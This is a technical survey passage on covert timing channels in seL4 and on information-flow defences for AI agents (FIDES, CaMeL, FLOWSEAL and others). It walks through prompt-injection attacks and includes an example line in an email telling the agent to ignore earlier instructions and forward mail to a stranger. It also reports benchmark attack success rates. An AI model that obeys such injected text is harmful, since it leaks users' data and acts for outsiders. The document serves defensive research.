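Ge and colleagues added what they call time protection to an experimental version of seL4. It is meant to stop one security domain, a group of programs under the same policy, from affecting how fast another runs. The kernel gives each domain its own part of a shared resource where it can, and otherwise resets the resource whenever it switches domains.

The kernel divides the larger caches by page colouring. A memory page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. The kernel gives each domain different colours. If a cache has size S, each item can go in any of w places, and a page has size P, then

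number of colours = S / (w × P).

A 1 MiB cache with w = 16 and 4 KiB pages has 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours.

The kernel can't divide the small caches inside each core this way, so it flushes (clears) them at every switch. A flush takes longer if the last domain changed a lot of data, and the next domain could measure the delay, so the kernel always waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, because even the kernel's code leaves traces in a cache.

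Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each symbol sent. They also shuffled the measurements to see how large a result chance alone could produce. A result above that level is evidence of a leak, but a lower result doesn't prove there is none. The table gives some of their results in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per symbol.

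| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in a shared cache, x86 | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache, x86 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache, x86 | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| First-level data cache, Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Flush time, seen in the length of a time slice, Arm | 1,400 | 16.3 | 24.6 |

The second-level cache on the x86 machine still leaked clearly. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data before a program requests it. Turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, against a chance level of 4.1.

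Switching domains on that machine took 30 microseconds instead of about 0.2. Flushing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds. The effect on whole programs was small. With an attacking program on the same core and time slices of 10 milliseconds, four benchmarks ranged from 5.5% slower to 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

The limits on configuration matter more for a website. With 16 colours there can be at most 16 fully separate domains, so a wiki with thousands of users could not give each user one. To stop deliberate leaks, the design also requires that only one domain run at a time, even on a machine with several cores, because two domains running at once could signal to each other through the connection to main memory, which time protection does not cover.

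### Hardware support and the unfinished proof

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof was possible if the hardware met certain requirements. Buckley and colleagues found a way to write the proof without predicting execution times. Their model records every memory address that a domain might touch. If those addresses stay within the domain's own part of the cache, and the hardware resets everything else and waits for a fixed time, then another domain's secrets can't affect the timing. They proved this for a single core and for domains that never communicate. The result applies to seL4 only if someone shows that the kernel meets the conditions.

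Ge and colleagues' earlier kernel read all its remaining shared data at each switch to leave the cache in a known state. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads can't guarantee this, because the result depends on the cache's rule for discarding data.

Researchers added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor. It clears all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a set time. The instruction adds about 0.4% to the size of the circuit. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) reports that a basic flush was not enough, because secondary components also held information. On this processor, Buckley and colleagues measured 9.6 millibits per symbol leaking through a shared kernel. With separate kernels they measured 0.1, no more than chance would produce.

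Mainstream processors still lag behind. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) notes that the x86 and Arm machines in the original tests could not flush some of the state inside a core, so some channels could not be closed. The RISC-V platform of his group, Trustworthy Systems at UNSW Sydney, now has `fence.t` and a large cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately, which is more flexible than colouring. According to the group's project page, *Time Protection*, a RISC-V task group is considering `fence.t` for the standard instruction set, and the company PlanV will verify the hardware.

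The project lost its funding for a time and restarted in January 2025. In his September 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison said that the first attempt to add address tracking to seL4's existing proofs had broken them in more than 685 places. His group is now trying to prove that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the C code depends on it. The waiting times also need a reliable upper limit on how long the kernel can take. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* reports that an analysis tool can now process the whole kernel.

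Domains can also leak information through the memory they use to communicate. When a public process writes to memory that a secret process may read, the labels allow information to flow only from the public process to the secret one. But reading the memory changes the cache, so the public process can later find out whether the secret process read it. Sison reports that copying the data between separate areas at each switch closes this channel, with an overhead of about 19% to 34% per page.

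### How long a secret takes to leak

Whether a channel matters depends on the size of the secret. The unprotected kernel channel sent 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. If the 0.6 millibits that remained under time protection were all real leakage, the rate would be 0.3 bits per second. The table compares these rates with a round figure of 100 bits per second. The arithmetic is illustrative and assumes perfect coding and a channel that never stops.

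| Secret | 395 bits/s | 100 bits/s | 0.3 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 0.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Bob's page, 32,000 bits | 81 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 hours |
| One terabyte, 8 × 10¹² bits | 640 years | 2,500 years | 850,000 years |

Ge and colleagues treat any channel that leaks less than 1 millibit per symbol as closed or negligible. That threshold is reasonable for a terabyte of records, but an encryption key could still leak through such a channel in minutes. It is better to keep a key away from untrusted code altogether, as OpenSSH's monitor does.

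Even the terabyte figure is reassuring only if the attacker needs the whole terabyte. A plug-in that can read all of it can search for passwords and send only those. An outside collaborator may need only a short message, such as whether a company plans to accept a bid, or a signal to begin an attack. The operator should compare the channel's capacity with the shortest message that would do harm.

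### The objection that some channel always remains

A common objection to containment is that covert channels can never be fully closed, and this seems right for ordinary hardware. Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that modern commodity processors allowed, at most, reducing the channels' capacity to suit the risk. `fence.t` may eventually change that for channels inside the core, but programs can also signal through heat and power use.

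Reducing capacity still protects large secrets, and it limits what a short-lived program can send. At 100 bits per second, a MoinMoin process that handles one request in 156 milliseconds and then exits can send about 16 bits. But a plug-in that runs on every request can send about 16,000 bits over a thousand requests, so the operator also has to count requests.

Denying the receiver a precise clock also reduces capacity. The research system Determinator gives programs only a virtual time that does not depend on real time. StopWatch runs three copies of a system and releases each output at the median of their times, which makes the system much slower. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny attackers real time except in extremely constrained settings. The wiki is not such a setting, because anyone who reads it over the network has a clock.

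The operator can instead control when replies leave. If the release program sends every page exactly one second after the request, the delay reveals nothing about Bob's diary. If it rounds the delay up to one of four fixed times, each reply's timing can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a page isn't ready by the last of those times, the program has to send an error message, which adds a fifth possible result and raises the limit to about 2.3 bits.

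## Labelling what an AI agent reads and does

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with the help of a large language model. The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a mailbox or send a message. The agent program therefore describes some tools to the model, such as one that reads Bob's email, and runs them when the model's output asks for them. It works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the conversation so far, which includes the developer's instructions, Bob's request and the results of earlier tool calls.
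2. The model's output is either a request for a tool call or a final answer to Bob.
3. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

Each part of an agent has a counterpart in Flume.

| Flume | AI agent |
|---|---|
| untrusted process | language model |
| the process's memory | the context window, which is the text the model receives |
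| system calls | tool calls |
| reference monitor | the loop that runs the tools |
| files and network connections | mailboxes, documents and websites that the tools can reach |

The model can affect the outside world only through the loop, so a check there covers every action, whatever led the model to request it. The trusted computing base is then the loop, the tools and the code that assigns labels. It does not have to include the model's judgement, which nobody knows how to verify.

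The model in an agent keeps nothing between queries, unlike a wiki process in Flume, which keeps what it has read until it exits. The agent's loop sends the conversation again with each query, so it can leave out text that the model does not need.

### Prompt injection through one email

Suppose Bob asks his agent to summarise his recent emails about a project and send the summary to his manager. The agent fetches the emails, including one in which a stranger has written a line telling the reader to ignore all earlier instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to the stranger's address. The model receives Bob's request and the stranger's line as parts of one text. It may treat the line as an instruction and request a call to the email tool, and an unprotected loop will run that call.

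This attack is called prompt injection. It works without any bug in the agent's code, because the model cannot reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its access to Bob's mailbox on behalf of a stranger who has none. The attack violates integrity when the stranger's text chooses the agent's action, and secrecy when Bob's email reaches the stranger.

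Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions and have built filters to detect them. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. A label check depends only on whether the email came from outside, so it does not have to recognise the attack.

### How FIDES assigns and checks labels

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. They assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions or Bob's request. The attacker can alter the outside data that tools fetch and see the effects of some tool calls.

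Every piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The secrecy part is public, secret, or a list of the people who may read the data. For example, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

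The two parts form a product of two lattices. One label may flow to another only if both parts permit it. Flume's integrity labels list endorsements and shrink as data flows. FIDES instead places U above T, so both parts can only move upwards, and a single join operation ⊔ updates them together.

The loop cannot observe which words in the context influenced the model's output. FIDES therefore assumes that all of them did. If the context contains messages m₁, …, mₙ, then

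label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ).

Flume makes the same assumption about a process, which carries Bob's tag whether or not it still holds data from his page. A tool's result and anything the tool writes get the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email in Bob's notes, the notes become untrusted too.

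Before each tool call, the loop compares these labels with a policy, and ordinary code makes the decision. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions:** The call and all its arguments must be trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** Everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of people the call will reach, then R ⊆ S.

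The confidentiality policy alone limits the damage from prompt injection but does not stop it. An attacker could still make the agent send an email to someone who was already allowed to read it. The consequential-action policy alone lets the agent release data, but only if trusted text led to the release, which is a form of robust declassification. Under both policies, an attacker can neither choose the action nor receive data he is not allowed to read under the labels.

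### Three emails and a message to a colleague

Suppose Bob asks the agent to send Alice his last three emails. She is a recipient of all three, but their other recipients differ, so only Alice and Bob may read the combined text. All three email bodies are untrusted, and one may contain a prompt injection. A basic agent puts everything in its context.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Policy check |
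|---|---|---|
| Bob makes his request | trusted, anyone may read | none |
| The model requests the emails | trusted, anyone may read | allowed |
| The loop adds the emails to the context | untrusted, only Alice and Bob may read | none |
| The model requests a message to Alice | untrusted, only Alice and Bob may read | blocked |

The message would satisfy the confidentiality policy, but the loop blocks it because the model requested it after reading untrusted text. The loop would block the message even if all three emails were harmless. In that case the block would be a false alarm, because an unprotected agent would have completed Bob's task.

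FIDES avoids many of these false alarms by hiding tool results in variables. If a result would raise the context's label, the loop stores it and shows the model only a name, such as `emails_0`. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Bob makes his request | trusted, anyone may read | none |
| The model requests the emails | trusted, anyone may read | allowed |
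| The loop stores the emails as `emails_0` | trusted, anyone may read | none |
| The model requests a message to Alice containing `emails_0` | trusted, anyone may read | allowed |

When the loop runs the last call, it replaces the name with the stored emails and their label. The call and the recipient are trusted because the model chose them after reading only Bob's request. The message body is still untrusted, so the strict form of the consequential-action policy would block the call. The designer has to relax that policy for this tool to allow an untrusted body while still requiring a trusted recipient. The injection then reaches Alice as part of an email, but it cannot change who receives the message.

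FIDES hides no more of a result from the model than necessary. For example, if a mail server has reliably recorded an email's date, the model can see the date while the subject and body stay hidden. The model can then plan with more information than if every result were hidden.

### Output types as labels

Some tasks require the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, to learn something from hidden text. For example, Bob may ask the agent to create a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting. The planner has to find out whether one does, but reading the emails would make its context untrusted, and the loop would then block the calendar tool.

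FIDES can instead give the emails to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and restrict its answer to a type chosen in advance. The software that generates the answer enforces the type, so an email that tells the quarantined model to write something else cannot make it do so. FIDES then adds the type to the label. Types form an order according to how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

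In the meeting task, the agent fetches the emails into a variable, asks the quarantined model for a yes or no, and shows the answer to the planner. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner has seen only one bit of untrusted data. A policy can accept "untrusted, yes/no" for the calendar tool while rejecting "untrusted, free text".

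The type bounds how much information one answer can carry, but not how many answers a context can contain. The join of two yes/no labels is still yes/no, so a context with 100 untrusted answers has the same type label as a context with one. A policy that relies on this bound also needs to limit the number of questions.

The stranger can still make the quarantined model answer yes when nobody has asked for a meeting, and can choose the details of the event. They can also make the model write a false or empty summary. Requiring trusted arguments would prevent this, but would also prevent the agent from sending any summary of a stranger's email.

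### The guarantee and why it stops short of noninterference

Costa and colleagues claim that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy. This property rules out copying secrets directly, but the agent's choice of actions can still leak them. Their definition applies the replay test of Schoepe and colleagues to tool calls. It also treats the model as deterministic, although most agents use models whose output is partly random.

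Suppose FIDES stores two public web pages in variables, and the planner then reads Bob's diary, which is secret but trusted because Bob wrote it. The planner posts one page to a public channel if the diary mentions a job interview, and the other if it doesn't. Each page keeps its public label, so a confidentiality policy that checks only the message's label allows either post. Anyone who sees the post and knows how the planner chose it learns one bit about the diary. The agent still satisfies explicit secrecy, because replaying the same actions with a different diary would publish the same page.

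Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive. In practice, it would forbid the agent from calling any tool that might write to a public place after calling one that might read a secret. Flume has a similar restriction and makes it tolerable by dividing the application into many short-lived processes. A personal agent is useful largely because one conversation can combine the user's private data with actions in the outside world, so the same restriction would remove more of its value.

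Explicit secrecy is a poor requirement for a malicious plug-in, which could satisfy it and still publish a whole page one bit at a time. It is more reasonable for FIDES, which also enforces an integrity policy. To run the same kind of attack on FIDES, an attacker has to get instructions into the planner's context. The context then becomes untrusted, and the loop blocks consequential calls. This protection depends on treating every call with visible effects as consequential, including a web search, because the site that receives the search can record it.

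### A stronger theorem in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues set out to prove noninterference for agents in general. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language with operations for prompting a model and for copying and clearing conversations. A program can use these operations to keep untrusted text in a separate conversation, so the designer does not have to build a fixed arrangement of models into the system. Every value and every conversation has a label, and the interpreter also labels the current point in the program.

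Suppose a program adds the message "x = true" to a public conversation only if a secret is true. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to add the message. Raising the conversation's label when the message arrives would not be enough, because a missing message would reveal the secret, just as the skipped assignment does in Fenton's example.

Stopping also reveals something, and the theorem does not rule out this leak, which makes it termination-insensitive. The theorem must also allow for the model's random choices, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of everything the observer might see under two different secrets. The probabilities for each secret may add up to less than 1, because the program may stop or run forever without a result. Noninterference requires that, for every pair of secrets, some third set of probabilities is at least as large as both sets for every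 outcome and still adds up to no more than 1.

Suppose the agent answers A or B with probability 0.5 each when the secret is 0. The table shows three possible behaviours when the secret is 1.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | No answer | Smallest third set | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | no |

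In the middle row, the secret affects only whether the program answers, so the definition permits this. In the last row, the secret changes the answer itself. If the program always finishes, the two sets must be identical. Otherwise, their statistical distance, a standard measure of how easily an observer could tell them apart, is at most the average probability that the program doesn't answer. In the middle row, that average is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

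The proof covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent runs. The Lean proof checker has verified it, and the verified interpreter is the program that calls the model. Programs may also endorse untrusted data, and Garby and colleagues prove that no endorsement can cause a leak of secrets, whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies. They describe FIDES as having a noninterference theorem, although its own paper claims only explicit secrecy.

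Like Krohn and Tromer's theorem, this one depends on its model of the outside world. To apply the theorem to the running interpreter, Garby and colleagues assume that each response from the language model is drawn from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation. A commercial service whose responses also depended on server load or earlier queries would not fit that assumption. The theorem also does not cover timing.

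They used the language to build an agent called Randori and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks and injection attacks. If the model's code fails on real data, the error message may contain untrusted text, which would make the model's next attempt untrusted too. Randori therefore lets the model write and repair its code against an artificial bank account and runs only the finished program on the real one.

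When not under attack, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 runs (75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points). Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem does not rule out such failures, because it protects secrecy when a program endorses data but does not guarantee that endorsing the data was wise. Randori's code is allowed to endorse data before the agent has read it. Removing this permission reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

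### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all of AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and an attack in which the attacker knows the names of the agent's tools.

Without policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, it never succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against the protected FIDES, but the researchers removed them after inspecting them by hand. The cases they removed across all the agents included calls that the loop had blocked, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though attacks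 may still have had other effects.

The labels also made the test easier than real use. AgentDojo does not supply labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Someone deploying an agent has no list of future attacks, and any field wrongly marked as trusted lets an injection through.

The more informative result is how many ordinary tasks the agents could still complete. The table gives the percentages completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

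| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was on average about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policy already allowed most tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data only made the tasks harder. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. Switching to the stronger o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68% and its average lead over the basic agent to 16 points.

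OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent could do with FIDES. The blocking does not depend on the model, so that part of the result should hold for newer ones. A better model will not remove every failure, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The labels do not cover whether the agent has good grounds for an action. In one banking task from the benchmark, the user asks the agent to change his password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The loop correctly allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the choice.

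### Why labels rise so quickly

Label creep is worse for an agent than for the MoinMoin wiki on Flume. A wiki process handles one request and exits, while an agent may read dozens of tool results in one conversation. If one result in ten is untrusted and the agent puts every result in its context, the chance that the context is still trusted after 20 results is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Secrecy labels also become more restrictive as the agent reads. After reading one email that only Alice and Bob may see and another that only Bob and Carol may see, the agent can send its conclusions only to Bob.

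Most of these restrictions are probably unnecessary, because a typical answer depends on only a few of the messages in the context, and researchers have tried to find out which ones. Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of running a document through an injection detector and marking it as trusted if it passes. The loop would still apply its rules exactly, but an attacker who fooled the detector would get past them.

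### Running the model again with fewer inputs

Costa and colleagues describe a more careful method, which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. It looks for a subset of the messages that is enough to produce a similar answer. The model then regenerates the answer from that subset alone, and the new answer's label is the join of those messages' labels.

Suppose Bob asks when Alice wants to meet, and the context contains a trusted email from Alice and an untrusted one from a stranger. If the model gives much the same answer without the stranger's email, the system uses the answer produced without it and labels that answer as trusted. The label is accurate for the answer's text, because the model wrote it without receiving the stranger's email. This part of the guarantee stays deterministic, since a mistake in choosing which emails to include may make the answer worse but cannot put the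 stranger's words into it.

The choice of subset can still leak information, because the system chooses after examining the full context. If a secret message affects which subset the system picks, the final answer can reveal part of the secret. An attacker's email might also affect which trusted messages the system leaves out. The method therefore suits a system that aims for explicit secrecy, but it would not satisfy noninterference unless the choice itself had a label. It also needs extra model queries, and it cannot help when the answer depends on the untrusted email.

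### Tracing influence after the run

Another approach is to examine the agent's log for signs that a particular source influenced a particular action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, NeuroTaint, that does this. It records where each piece of text came from and stores that record with anything the agent saves to long-term memory. If the agent uses a stranger's document to write a note on Monday and reads the note before taking an action on Thursday, NeuroTaint can still connect that action to the document.

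For each sensitive action, the tool first checks for content copied from a source. It looks for a unique marker it added to the source text, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, comparing both the whole source and small pieces of it. If it finds no match, a language model judges whether the agent would have taken the same action had the source contained something neutral. This last test resembles the two-run test for noninterference, except that a model predicts the second run.

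Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 cases they built themselves, half of which contained a real flow. It had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, which means about 16 false alarms and 13 missed flows. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for their version of FIDES.

The comparison does not show that FIDES protects less. NeuroTaint is designed to identify actual influence, while FIDES by design treats all possible influence as real, which this test counts as a mistake. Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES misses cases in which a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool. Under the rules in the FIDES paper, however, the search result would make the context untrusted, and the loop would block the new call if the policy treated it as consequential. The memory cases are a fairer criticism, because a label gives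 no protection if the agent saves the text without it.

NeuroTaint gives no deterministic guarantee. Its results depend on similarity thresholds and a model's assessments, and it runs after the agent has acted. If a designer used it to decide which labels to remove, an attacker could look for wording that it misses. It is better suited to investigating incidents, which requires a reliable log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of logs that would reveal tampering. They list FIDES and NeuroTaint as not yet peer-reviewed.

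### Tracking which records the agent has read

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that tracks individual private records. Each record has an identifier, an owner and a list of people who may receive it. When a tool returns data, code outside the model scans it for registered records and notes their identifiers. Before the agent writes or sends anything, the same code checks the destination. It allows messages to people the owner trusts and blocks messages to people on a blocklist. For anyone else, it gives the records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which must answer SAFE or BLOCKED.

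This reduces creep because reading a private record no longer blocks every later message to an outsider. If the agent has read Mark's medical diagnosis, it can still send his former wife general advice about parenting, as long as the checking model detects nothing from the diagnosis in the message.

Shim and colleagues tested FLOWSEAL against attacks that do not use prompt injection. In one, the attacker shares a page of true and false statements about Mark's health and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing secret, but the statements it leaves reveal the truth. This implicit flow would defeat a filter that looks only for private text in the agent's output. The attack extracted 75.6% of the private items from an agent protected only by detailed instructions, and 2.3% from one with FLOWSEAL. On harmless tasks, FLOWSEAL's success rate was 72.4%, close to the best alternative's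 75.9%. But when the owner was willing to share, FLOWSEAL delivered the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, while the other defences delivered them in 61% or more.

The guarantee is only partly deterministic. The model that runs the agent cannot skip the check, and code decides whether a destination is trusted. But the theorem rules out a leak to an unauthorised person unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. Shim and colleagues measured how much depends on that answer, using an attack that asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. With the checker working, 0.5% of private items leaked, compared with 24.9% when they replaced it with one that always answered SAFE. With one that always answered BLOCKED, 1.3% leaked, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

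FLOWSEAL also leaves prompt injection out of its threat model, so it has no integrity labels to stop instructions in a stranger's email from controlling the agent's actions. The check would still apply to any message the agent sends because of an injection, but the injection might instead make the agent delete Bob's files or make a payment, which the check would miss because no private record is sent.

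## Keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans

A stranger's email can make an agent delete Bob's files only if the email's text reaches the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed keeping untrusted text away from the planner altogether. FIDES uses a similar division, but its planner may read untrusted text if it takes no consequential actions afterwards.

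### Two models and a controller

The planner receives Bob's request and may call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes data between the two models. If Bob asks for a summary of his latest email, the work goes as follows:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
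3. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to Bob, and the controller fills in the text.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it cannot reach the planner. Willison lets the controller pass an answer to the planner after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. This is a form of endorsement, like the restricted output types in FIDES. All other output stays hidden from the planner, even after it has passed through several models, because an injection can make one model repeat it in the output that the next model reads.

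Data can still leak through Bob, who might follow an instruction in the summary to paste scrambled text into a website. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

### How CaMeL runs one request

The pattern also lets injected text change the data that a plan uses. Suppose Bob asks his agent to send the meeting notes to Julie, whose address is in the notes. The planner correctly decides to send an email, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a line injected into the notes can make it return a stranger's address instead. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The researchers' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels.

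CaMeL's planner writes a whole program from Bob's request before any tool runs. The language is a restricted form of Python. For this request, the program might be:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Julie's address", notes)
send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. The sources serve as an integrity label and the readers as a secrecy label. The interpreter also tracks which values each new value depends on, so it treats `address` as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, it runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy as a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

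Suppose outsiders can edit the notes. Also suppose the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the message, but it accepts an untrusted body. The table shows what a line injected into the notes could do.

| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace Julie's address | the value changes, but the policy blocks the email because the address came from the notes |
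| Change what Julie reads | succeeds, because the policy accepts an untrusted body |
| Delete Bob's files | fails, because the program contains no call that deletes anything |

The policy would block the email even if nobody had tampered with the notes, because the genuine address has the same label as a false one. The system can then ask Bob to approve the recipient. A better program would look up Julie in Bob's own contacts, which the designer can label as trusted, so the email could go out without a prompt.

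Injected text can also determine which part of the program runs. Suppose Bob adds, "and if the notes mention a follow-up meeting, put it in my calendar." The program sends the quarantined model a yes/no question and creates an event if the answer is yes. Anyone who can edit the notes can make the answer yes. If the program loops over a list that the quarantined model extracts, the attacker can also influence how many times the loop runs. The attacker still cannot add a kind of action that the planner did not write into the program.

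Whether this matters depends on what the branches do. An unwanted calendar entry is a nuisance, but a program that sends a contract when an email appears to approve it lets the email's author control the release, which robust declassification forbids. The check on readers still limits who can receive the contract, but not when the program sends it.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter also has a gap. It blocks an email sent from inside a branch that tests Bob's bank balance, but it misses the leak in a version of Fenton's program, where a skipped assignment leaves a public variable that reveals whether the balance is above some threshold. CaMeL has no proof of soundness, which would have required closing this gap.

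### Privilege separation, declassifiers and a standard for leaks

CaMeL divides authority much as OpenSSH does with privilege separation. The quarantined model corresponds to OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, which handles untrusted data, and the interpreter corresponds to the monitor. But the child can send requests to the monitor, while the quarantined model only returns a value to a step the planner has already chosen. CaMeL also labels that value, so a later policy check can take into account that an attacker may have influenced it, whereas OpenSSH's monitor has to check each value when it arrives.

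Flume's exceptions are in the release programs that hold b−, and CaMeL's are in its policies. A policy that accepts an untrusted message body endorses it for that one use, and Bob's approval of an unknown recipient endorses the address. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 such policies for the tools in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES. One person could review that many, but someone still has to write them and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users could do this, and says he has trouble with such rules even after two decades working on application security.

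Reviewers also need to decide which leaks count as failures. Noninterference would reject a calendar assistant that tells strangers when Bob is free, even if Bob wants it to. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two values of Bob's private data apart, some input would also let him tell them apart using the reference agent.

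If an injected instruction makes the assistant send Bob's calendar to a stranger who has not asked for a meeting, the agent passes, because the stranger could have obtained the calendar with a genuine request. If the injection also makes it include a password-reset code, the agent fails, because the reference agent would never send the code. In the two-model pattern, Dongol assumes the attacker can choose how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything in the query. If the planner asks the quarantined model to draft a reply using both a stranger's email and Bob's private file, the draft may therefore contain the file. The planner should give the quarantined model only what the question needs, and the answer must keep its reader label.

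Relative security says nothing about usefulness. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call passes the test.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner cannot write a program for a task whose steps can be determined only from the untrusted data. If Bob asks the agent to find out why a payment failed and fix it, the right action may depend on an error message that the planner is not allowed to read. The planner can write a branch for each cause it expects, but an unexpected cause leaves the task unfinished. It must also write code to process each tool's output without seeing that output, so developers have to document the exact format of every result.

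Policies block further tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a variant in which the planner writes its program one line per turn instead of all at the start. The planner can then adapt to the few facts it is allowed to learn along the way, but it still can't see the text in its variables. According to the paper, neither variant of the two-model split necessarily protects the data passed between steps.

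Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, take a different approach, in which a sub-agent that has read untrusted text keeps its tools but has to pass label checks. Their system, ELBA, works inside the programming language Haskell:

1. A developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, a list of available tools and the type of result required. In Haskell, this type also limits what effects a program may have, such as writing to files.
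2. A language model writes a program. If the program does not match the type, the compiler rejects it before it runs and the model tries again.
3. The program runs. It may read some data and call `agent` again to decide what to do next. The new sub-agent must obey the same restrictions as its parent or stricter ones.

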